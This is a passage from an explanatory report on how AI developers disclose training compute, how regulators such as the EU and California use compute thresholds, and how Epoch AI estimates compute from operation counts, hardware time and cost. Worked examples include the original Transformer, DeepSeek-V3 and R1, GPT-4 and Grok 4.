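These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in May 2026. This postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated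 October 2026), but didn't delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months. If the threshold were raised, fewer companies would have to notify the Commission, and regulators would receive fewer compute figures without having to ask for them.

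California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define which models it covers, but it doesn't require developers to file or publish a model's total training compute. Large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to ZwillGen (2025), another law firm. Developers making less than $500 million face lighter transparency requirements, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At most, outsiders could infer from a company's filings that a model had passed 10²⁶ operations. That would give a database a lower bound, but not a very informative one, since the largest estimate is already over nine times as high.

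### Reasons for withholding figures

In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive concern is that a rival that knows a model's training compute can work out roughly how many chips it would need to build something similar, and can combine the figure with details such as the model's price and speed to guess its size. The same information could also harm safety by helping less careful developers catch up or encouraging them to race.

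A training compute total reveals much less than a model's design or training data would. It doesn't show how the developer divided the compute between parameters and tokens, or which algorithms it used. Outsiders can also estimate totals that developers keep secret. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's total from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and uses it as an example of a Speculative entry, which could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction. Competitors with good industry contacts may know more, so secrecy may most affect researchers and the public. Our World in Data has called on developers to publish the figures.

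Developers could also disclose compute figures only to selected parties. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies disclose the expected compute of a frontier model before training starts, either publicly or only to trusted partners such as their home governments. It argues that advance notice would help others prepare and make companies more accountable. The EU's notification rule is close to the confidential option. Confidential disclosure addresses most of the competitive objection, but it doesn't provide figures for public databases.

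### Checking what developers report

Regulators still have to decide whether to believe the compute figures that developers report. In November 2026, three civil society groups and their co-signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They argued that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results, according to the summary of their letter in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That capacity is currently limited. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

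A simple check is to estimate a training run's compute in two ways and see whether the results agree, as they do for Llama 3.1 405B. A study in the EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses this check, along with protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Whistleblowers and monitoring could also reveal training runs that a company never declared, which comparing reported figures cannot do.

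Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a more thorough system on 17 November. Each AI company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, recording the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For each research job, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs that job started. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, after which a third-party auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen suggested that companies first include these disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks and later move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports.

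The proposal is mainly for verifying that companies are slowing down capabilities research, so it wouldn't directly produce a FLOP figure for any model. The log has no field for the model a research job contributed to, so an auditor would have to trace the relevant jobs through their code, data and links, add up the hours, and convert them to FLOP using the chips' utilization. But the log would include the failed runs, experiments and data generation that developers usually leave out of published totals, so an auditor could see what a reported figure covers and how much it omits.

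Companies might try to cheat, for example by using outside computing power that never enters the log or by labelling capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version isn't robust to this. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong incentives to mislead them.

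## Estimates from counting operations

If a developer doesn't publish a compute total, Epoch's staff can often calculate one from the model's design and the amount of training data. For most language models, this method, operation counting, comes down to a single multiplication, often written C = 6ND:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

### Where the six comes from

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each parameter by one of its layer's inputs and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

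The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and involves two calculations for each. The first is how the error would change if each parameter changed, which determines the adjustments. The second is how the error would change if each of the layer's inputs changed. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the result is used in that layer's calculations. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6.

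Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes some small deviations. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass results to, so its backward pass takes only as much computation as its forward pass. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but developers usually do it once per large batch of examples, so it adds very little per example. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, saves almost no computation, because the software usually multiplies the switched-off values by zero instead of skipping them.

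For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 2,430 billion FLOP per token. *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 2,448 billion. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so either figure gives a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Meta published. Meta may well have used the same rule, so the match isn't an independent check.

"Tokens" here means every token the model processed, including repeats. Many papers give the number of training steps and the batch size instead of the dataset size. The product of steps and batch size already includes repeats, so also multiplying by the number of epochs would make the estimate too high.

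The parameter count can also be ambiguous, because some researchers include embeddings and others leave them out. A language model's embedding table stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, but the output layer, which turns the model's final numbers into a prediction, can be just as large and does need multiplication. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), which compares a count of each component with the simple rule, notes that embeddings make little difference in large models. In small models, they can be a sizeable share of the parameters.

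### Other kinds of layer

The rule of six assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token, but image models often reuse parameters. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and applies the same few parameters at every position, so the rule greatly underestimates its compute. A forward pass takes about two operations per connection, even when several connections share a parameter. For models that reuse parameters, Epoch AI adds up these operations layer by layer, multiplies by three to include the backward pass, and multiplies by the number of examples and the number of epochs.

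| Layer | Forward-pass FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, n inputs to m outputs | 2nm |
| Convolutional, f filters of size k × k on an h × w image with c channels, moving s pixels at a time | 2k²hwcf / s² |
| Simple recurrent, n inputs to m outputs | 2(n + m)m |
| GRU (a recurrent layer with three sets of parameters) | 6(n + m)m |
| LSTM (a recurrent layer with four sets of parameters) | 8(n + m)m |
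| Word embedding | 0 |
| Attention, width d, sequence of L tokens | 8d² + 4Ld |

The attention formula is a simplified version of Epoch's for the usual case, where the layer's inputs and outputs have the same width. Recurrent layers process a sequence one item at a time, so their operation count must also be multiplied by the sequence length.

Epoch AI's documentation gives the wrong formula for convolutional layers, with h²w² in place of k²hw. The table above uses the correct formula from Epoch AI's older article, but that article's worked example uses the wrong one. The example is a hypothetical network that reads sequences of 20 images, each 400 pixels square. It gives 1.0 × 10¹² FLOP per image for the convolutional layer, but the correct formula gives 1.6 × 10⁸. After the correction, the LSTM layer that follows requires the most compute, although the example leaves it out of the total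 as if it were negligible. The training total falls from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a factor of 700. No database entry depends on this example, but applying the documentation's formula to a real image model would give a figure that is far too high.

### Attention in long sequences

Almost all current language models are transformers, which use attention layers to let each token draw on other tokens in the sequence. Part of the attention computation, the 4Ld in the table, involves no parameters, so the rule of six omits it. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on a model of single-cell biology, includes it when estimating its own training compute. For each layer, it counts 2L²d operations for comparing every token with every other and another 2L²d for combining the results, which comes to 4Ld for each of the L tokens. The rest of a transformer uses the same number of operations per token regardless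 of sequence length, as the component-by-component counts in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) show.

A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, so its forward pass takes 24d² FLOP per token before this extra term, which adds a fraction of about L / 6d. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192, so attention would add about a sixth at 8,192 tokens and would double the FLOP per token at about 49,000. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* similarly puts the doubling point at around 50,000 tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 it is only about 5,000 when the model generates text, because its attention layers use less memory but more arithmetic.

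Developers have usually done most of their pretraining on fairly short sequences, so leaving out attention operations rarely changes an estimate much. The omission matters more when a model trains on long documents or long chains of reasoning.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. In its mixture-of-experts layers, every token goes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. The idle experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Epoch AI counts only active parameters.

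DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times as much and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. That total would be impossible, because even at the peak speed Epoch AI assumes for the chips, they could have done only about a quarter of that many operations in the hours DeepSeek reported.

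*How DeepSeek Did It* gives 250 billion FLOP per token for this model, while the rule gives 222 billion. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference. A larger risk is that a developer publishes only the total number of parameters, which makes the estimate much less certain because staff have to guess the active share.

### Why Epoch prefers counting

Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilization. The number of operations depends on the model and its data, not on the speed of the chips. Counting also works for many older papers that describe the network in detail but not the computer.

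The two methods usually agree fairly well. When Epoch AI tried both on a few models with enough published detail, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

Software tools called profilers can count operations automatically. Epoch AI found that several worked for the forward pass, but none of those it tried, including Nvidia's and PyTorch's own, met its needs for measuring training. Some operations were missing from the totals. Profilers also need a running copy of the model, which outsiders often don't have. Most estimates therefore still depend on someone reading a paper and entering the right numbers into a formula, which is easy to get wrong.

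### The 2017 Transformer

Epoch's documentation demonstrates the method on the original Transformer, a Google translation model, and estimates its training compute at 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the model, gives enough detail to check the calculation.

The example uses the larger of the paper's two main models, which represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers. It has six encoder layers, which read the source sentence, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. Each batch contained about 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens. The encoder processes source tokens and the decoder processes target tokens, so one pair of tokens, one of each kind, uses the whole model once. Over 300,000 steps, the model processed about 7.5 billion pairs. Applying the rule of six to all 50,000 tokens per batch would give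 double the correct estimate.

For a single trip, Epoch AI counts 18 attention blocks at 2.6 million FLOP each, 12 fully connected blocks at 17 million each, and an output layer at 61 million, which add up to about 310 million. Multiplying by three to account for the backward pass and then by 7.5 billion gives 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the arithmetic is correct.

But the documentation uses the wrong input size for the attention "heads", 16 of which work in parallel in each attention block. It gives each head an input of 64 numbers, as if the 1,024 numbers were divided among them. In the paper, each head takes all 1,024 numbers as input and outputs 64. With this correction, an attention block requires 8.5 million FLOP, more than three times as many. The documentation also assumes a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, but the paper's English–German model used about 37,000, which somewhat increases the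 computation in the output layer. After both corrections, the total is 9.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The rule of six gives almost the same result. The paper reports 213 million parameters, and 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion is 9.6 × 10¹⁸.

| Estimate for the large Transformer | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Epoch's documentation, layer by layer | 6.97 × 10¹⁸ |
| Rule of six | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Layer by layer, with the paper's dimensions | 9.7 × 10¹⁸ |
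| Vaswani and colleagues, from hardware | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The mistake was easy to miss because the documentation also calculates the number of parameters and gets 210 million, very close to the paper's figure. That calculation has the same error in the attention blocks, which makes it about 53 million parameters too low. But it also counts separate tables for the input embeddings, output embeddings and output layer, although Vaswani and colleagues used a single shared table. This adds about 54 million parameters, so the two errors almost cancel. Nothing offsets the attention error in the compute estimate, because looking up embeddings takes no arithmetic and the documentation counts the output layer only once.

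The paper's estimate of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is 2.4 times the corrected count. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied eight Nvidia P100 chips by 3.5 days and by 9.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip. They described this speed as an estimate of what the chip could sustain, but it is close to the P100's theoretical peak. The corrected count implies that each chip averaged about 4 trillion FLOP/s, or 42% of the assumed speed, which is a normal utilization. The gap is similar for the paper's smaller model, with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP estimated from hardware and about 9.8 × 10¹⁷ from the rule of six.

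The best of these figures is therefore about 9.7 × 10¹⁸. The documentation's estimate is 28% too low, which is well within the factor of three that Epoch allows for a Confident entry.

### Reinforcement learning

The rule of six undercounts the compute used in reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating each token takes a forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it uses the usual 6.

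*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) therefore counts 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The figure rises to 10 if the developer also runs the answers through a reference copy of the model, which helps keep the trained model from changing too much at once. The rule of six would miss 25% of the compute in the first case and 40% in the second.

Discarded answers add more compute. If a developer generates four answers of equal length and trains on only one, each token used for training takes 14 FLOP per parameter. Checking answers with a simple rule takes very little compute, but a learned scoring model may take a lot, so *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) treats scoring as a separate part of the compute budget, alongside generation and updates.

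An estimate can depend heavily on undisclosed settings, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI soon estimated the compute for the main part of this training, which produced a version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek hadn't published the batch size, so Epoch used one from the company's earlier work, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each. At about 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per answer, the model would have generated 2 trillion tokens. Epoch's estimate was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute.

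This estimate also used 8 FLOP per active parameter, but for a different reason. It counted 4 for generation, because attention in V3 takes so much compute at that length, and 4 for the backward pass. A separate forward pass during the update would raise the total to 10.

Epoch AI warned that the batch size was the largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later published the actual settings in an expanded version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step. Epoch had assumed 65,536. If the other assumptions stay the same, the total falls to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate and 0.2% of V3's pretraining compute.

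An estimate from chip time is higher. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours on H800s, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. At the speed the chips reached during V3's pretraining, they would have done about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times the new count. Some of the gap may come from longer answers, since the limit was 32,768 tokens for most of the training and 65,536 towards the end. The chips probably also ran much more slowly than in pretraining, for example while waiting for the longest answers to finish.

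Turning V3 into R1, including training R1-Zero and creating training data, took a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of V3's pretraining time. Leaving out this work would therefore barely change R1's entry, whichever estimate is right.

The share was even smaller for some other reasoning models from 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra at around 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. The Phi-4 estimate uses the rule of six and so leaves out generation, but the share would still be tiny if generation were included. Both models had first learned from examples written by other companies' reasoning models, which may have reduced how much reinforcement learning they needed.

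Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may not stay this low. OpenAI reported that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. If such jumps had continued every few months, reinforcement learning compute would have caught up with the largest training totals within about a year. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a training recipe by its parameter count, pretraining tokens and reinforcement learning compute. In its experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose as the total compute budget grew.

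If a developer split its compute evenly between pretraining and later training, counting only the pretraining tokens would give half the true total. That estimate would still be within a factor of three, but estimates made this way would always be too low. Newer models would appear to have used less compute than they did, and the measured growth in training compute would be too slow.

### Distillation and synthetic data

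Distillation and training on synthetic data use one model, the teacher, to generate data for training another, the student. The rule of six still gives the compute used to train the student, but it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to run it, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The examples average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on the data two or three times, which took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. If models of V3's size generated all the text, that took at least 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three times as much, plus the compute for any answers that DeepSeek discarded. For the 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning took over ten times as much compute as generating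 the data.

Both amounts are small next to the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain the teacher. Adding that compute to each student's entry would reflect where much of the student's reasoning ability came from, but would count the same pretraining run six times. Epoch AI's instructions for estimating compute include base models but don't mention teachers or synthetic data. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher.

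A similar problem arises when a developer adds new parts to an existing model and freezes the old parameters. The frozen part still processes the data, which takes at least 2 FLOP per parameter. *Know, then Draw* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the rule of six to compare its two training stages and states that this leaves out the frozen model's forward pass in the second stage. In one of its models, the frozen and trained parts each have about 260 million parameters. If both processed the same number of tokens, including the frozen part would raise the second stage's compute by about a third.

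Sometimes outsiders can't establish whether a model was trained with a teacher model. In January 2025, news reports claimed that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek hasn't released the training data, so outsiders can't check its denial directly.

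## Estimates from hardware, training time and cost

Operation counting requires a parameter count and a token count, and companies often publish neither for their largest models. Epoch's staff can then try to estimate training compute from the computer that did the work. The formula has four factors:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Developers often combine the first two into chip-days or chip-hours. For example, 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days.

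Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that completes pictures. OpenAI wrote that it trained one version, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a theoretical peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only the type of chip and the number of chip-days, so Epoch had to assume the utilization. It also had to assume the number format, because the V100 reaches the peak speed used in the estimate only with 16-bit numbers.

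### Chip type and peak speed

If a paper doesn't name the chip, staff can often infer it from the developer and the year. Google usually trains on its own chips, called TPUs, and the date suggests which generation. Without such clues, Epoch AI's original instructions recommend using the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers, taken from a table that covers 35 publications.

That table probably contains an error. It puts the average 16-bit peak at 420 trillion FLOP/s in both 2019 and 2020, which is over three times the V100's peak and well above the 312 trillion of its successor, the A100. Google advertised that figure for a board with four TPU chips, so the table seems to list a board as one chip. An estimate that multiplies this average by the number of individual chips could be several times too high.

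Even when staff know which chip was used, they have to choose the right speed from its data sheet. Nvidia lists a higher speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but Epoch considers that figure relevant only to running finished models. Some chips also come in two versions, one for large servers and a slower plug-in card.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) seems to mix up these two versions of the H800. It uses the server version's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but its peak of 1,513 trillion for 8-bit numbers matches the card's. The server version should reach about 1,980 trillion for 8-bit numbers, because it has the same peak as the H100, which handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones according to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The lower figure makes the estimated training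 cost of one model in the analysis about 30% too high.

### Number format

For models from before 2019, Epoch usually assumes 32-bit numbers. For large models that companies trained later, it assumes the fastest format the chip supports, since companies have the engineers to make it work and a strong reason to save money. University models are harder to judge. Several PhD students told Epoch that they mostly didn't try to optimize their training runs, so they used whatever number format was the software's default. One said, "I press the train button and wait". Since mid-2020, PyTorch, a popular framework, has automatically switched to 16-bit numbers on hardware that supports them.

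MedBERT, a model of patients' health records, shows how much the number format can matter. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100 but didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's tensor cores, circuits specialized for matrix multiplication. At 30% utilization, a week with tensor cores comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Without them, the V100's 16-bit peak is about a quarter as high, which would reduce the total to 5.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

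Epoch puts the uncertainty for MedBERT at this factor of 4, which is enough to move an entry from Confident to Likely. The uncertainty could be somewhat larger, because the V100's 32-bit peak is even lower, at about an eighth of the tensor-core peak. But slower arithmetic usually reaches a higher share of its peak, which would offset part of the difference.

### Training time

Training time is easy to misread. "Two weeks on eight GPUs" could mean that all eight ran for two weeks, or that they used two weeks of chip time in total, which would be an eighth of the compute. The number of chips can also change during a run, for example if a company expands its cluster. If the developer doesn't report the training time, Epoch may assume a typical duration for similar models.

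Long runs also stop when chips fail, and the developer then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. An estimate that uses the full time from start to finish needs a utilization that includes these interruptions. If the utilization comes from a short test without failures, the estimate will be too high.

### Utilization

Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI measured utilization between 30% and 75% for most designs on a single GPU. Large clusters have lower utilization, usually 30% to 50%, because more data has to travel between chips.

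Developers have achieved higher utilization over time. GPT-3's training reached about 25%, while Google later reported 56.5% for its language model LaMDA. For an ordinary pretraining run, though, a wrong guess about utilization causes only a small error. If staff assume 40% and the true value is between 30% and 50%, the compute estimate is off by a third at most. An entry can therefore be Confident even if utilization is the only factor that staff had to assume.

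Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because generating answers uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800s, which have slower connections than H100s. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5% to 20%, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. If a developer split its chip-hours evenly between pretraining at 40% utilization and reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilization would be 25%. Applying 40% to all the hours would make the estimate 1.6 times the true figure.

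The database has separate fields for model FLOP utilization (MFU), which excludes work such as recomputation, and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU), which includes it.

*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) illustrates the difference with an experiment that ran training steps for a model of GPT-3's size on A100s. The first setup repeated the entire forward pass, while a second, more efficient setup repeated only a few operations that take little compute.

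| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 18.13 seconds | 13.75 seconds |
| HFU | About 52% | 52.8% |
| MFU | About 39% | 51.4% |

The two percentages for full recomputation follow from the step times and the extra forward pass. The chips were about equally busy in both cases, but with full recomputation a quarter of their work repeated earlier calculations. Multiplying chip time by peak speed and the HFU of 52% would therefore give a third more FLOP than the model needed. MFU is the right measure for Epoch because it wants to estimate only the compute that the model needed.

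### GPT-4 and leaked figures

For large commercial models, staff often lack several of the factors and must rely on leaks, interviews or rumors. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, but SemiAnalysis' *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* described the model in full, using information gathered "from many sources". According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked figures, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at an MFU of 32% to 36%. The account attributed the low utilization partly to numerous failures that forced restarts.

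The middle of these ranges gives:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The low ends give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and the high ends 2.4 × 10²⁵. SemiAnalysis put the total at 2.15 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵, which it also calculated from hardware and training time.

SemiAnalysis later repeated the same total and training time but with about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips, the utilization would have to be 40% to 44%, which contradicts the earlier account. The total didn't change with the number of chips, so it probably came from another calculation, such as an operation count.

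Calculating from the leaked figures gives a range of only about 25%, but that range doesn't account for the possibility that the sources were wrong. The estimate therefore counts as Speculative.

An error in the estimate for GPT-4 can carry over to estimates based on it. The company Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the older Inflection-2, which scored lower on a range of benchmarks. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute, and entered 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for it too.

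### Grok 4 and public statements

xAI has published no FLOP total for Grok 4, so Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3. Elon Musk had said that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported. The article inferred from the timing that xAI had used its Colossus cluster, which then had about 100,000 H100s. R&D World put Grok 3's training at around 200 million GPU-hours, which would have taken all those chips 83 days.

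xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes a training run on Colossus, by then a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3.

Epoch AI combined details about Grok 3 with assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up to estimate that training took 246 million H100-hours. It puts the total at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both figures are very uncertain.

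At the H100's 16-bit peak, 246 million hours would come to roughly 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate requires a utilization of about 57%. That is above the normal range for large runs, and reinforcement learning would normally lower the average. With 8-bit numbers, the required utilization is about 28%, which is more plausible. Either xAI did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, or at least one of the two figures is inaccurate.

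The phrase "pretraining scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that reinforcement learning took as many chip-hours as pretraining, or as many operations. If the chip-hours were equal, reinforcement learning would have used considerably fewer operations. Epoch's 246 million hours are only 23% more than the figure reported for Grok 3, so if xAI spent equal chip time on the two phases, the true number of hours could be much higher.

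Musk's summary would give a far larger total. According to R&D World, he said that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, making "100 times more training than Grok 2". Epoch estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2, so Grok 4 would have taken 3 × 10²⁷. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 200,000 H100s would need over 14 months for that, but xAI released Grok 4 only five months after Grok 3. The second tenfold increase probably applied only to reinforcement learning, as xAI's other statements suggest, so the two increases can't be multiplied to estimate total compute.

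### From a budget to FLOP

Sometimes the only clue is what the training cost. Denain and Wu use a formula that converts FLOP into dollars, and it also works in reverse:

training compute = budget ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, one dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than the whole training run of AlexNet.

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Mistral Large, a language model from the French company Mistral, by dividing the known cost of training by Scaleway's GPU rental prices. The estimate was 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. An hourly price 10% higher than Epoch assumed would have lowered the estimate to the threshold.

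Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch estimated that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and entered 3.4 × 10²⁵ in its database.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the wording. Suppose the phrase means $20 million to $80 million, an H100-hour costs $1.50 to $3, and utilization is 30% to 50%. The total could then be from 7 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 13. The budget contributes a factor of 4, the price a factor of 2, and utilization a factor of less than 2. If Anthropic used 8-bit numbers, the upper end could be higher.

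The price per chip-hour also depends on what the cost includes. According to Epoch AI, the cost field in its database includes electricity and the share of the hardware's purchase price that the training run used up. For Llama 2-70B, this comes to $1.1 million, or about 64 cents for each of the 1.72 million chip-hours. Dividing that cost by a rental price of $1.50 an hour would give 735,000 chip-hours, less than half the true number.

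A cost figure can't be used to check a compute estimate if it was derived from that estimate. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the declining value of the chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations started from the same 246 million H100-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that the number of hours is right.

Finally, the budget must cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research and development compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Estimating the training compute of OpenAI's released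 models from its whole research and development compute budget would therefore give a figure about ten times too high.

### Why a cluster's size is only an upper bound

Satellite images, building permits and company announcements can reveal how many chips a data center holds. This number helps to estimate a single model's training compute if there is also evidence that the developer trained the model there and for how long. Epoch AI had such evidence for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Based partly on satellite images, it estimated that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It also estimated that the training lasted 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024 and ending in September.

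Epoch used these figures to estimate the cost, but they can also be used to estimate compute. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision come to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, a figure Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. Even 40,000 chips for 90 days at 30% utilization would yield 9.2 × 10²⁵, so at least one line of evidence must be misleading. OpenAI may have used only some of the chips for GPT-4.5, or used them for only part of that time.

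Without evidence about a particular model, the size of a cluster shows only how much compute the model could have used. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. A model trained there for three months could have used 70 times GPT-4's compute, about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or only a hundredth of that if the other chips were doing something else.

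Companies use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on compute for running models for users. Final training runs cost about $500 million, or 7% of the total. Their share of the operations performed was probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

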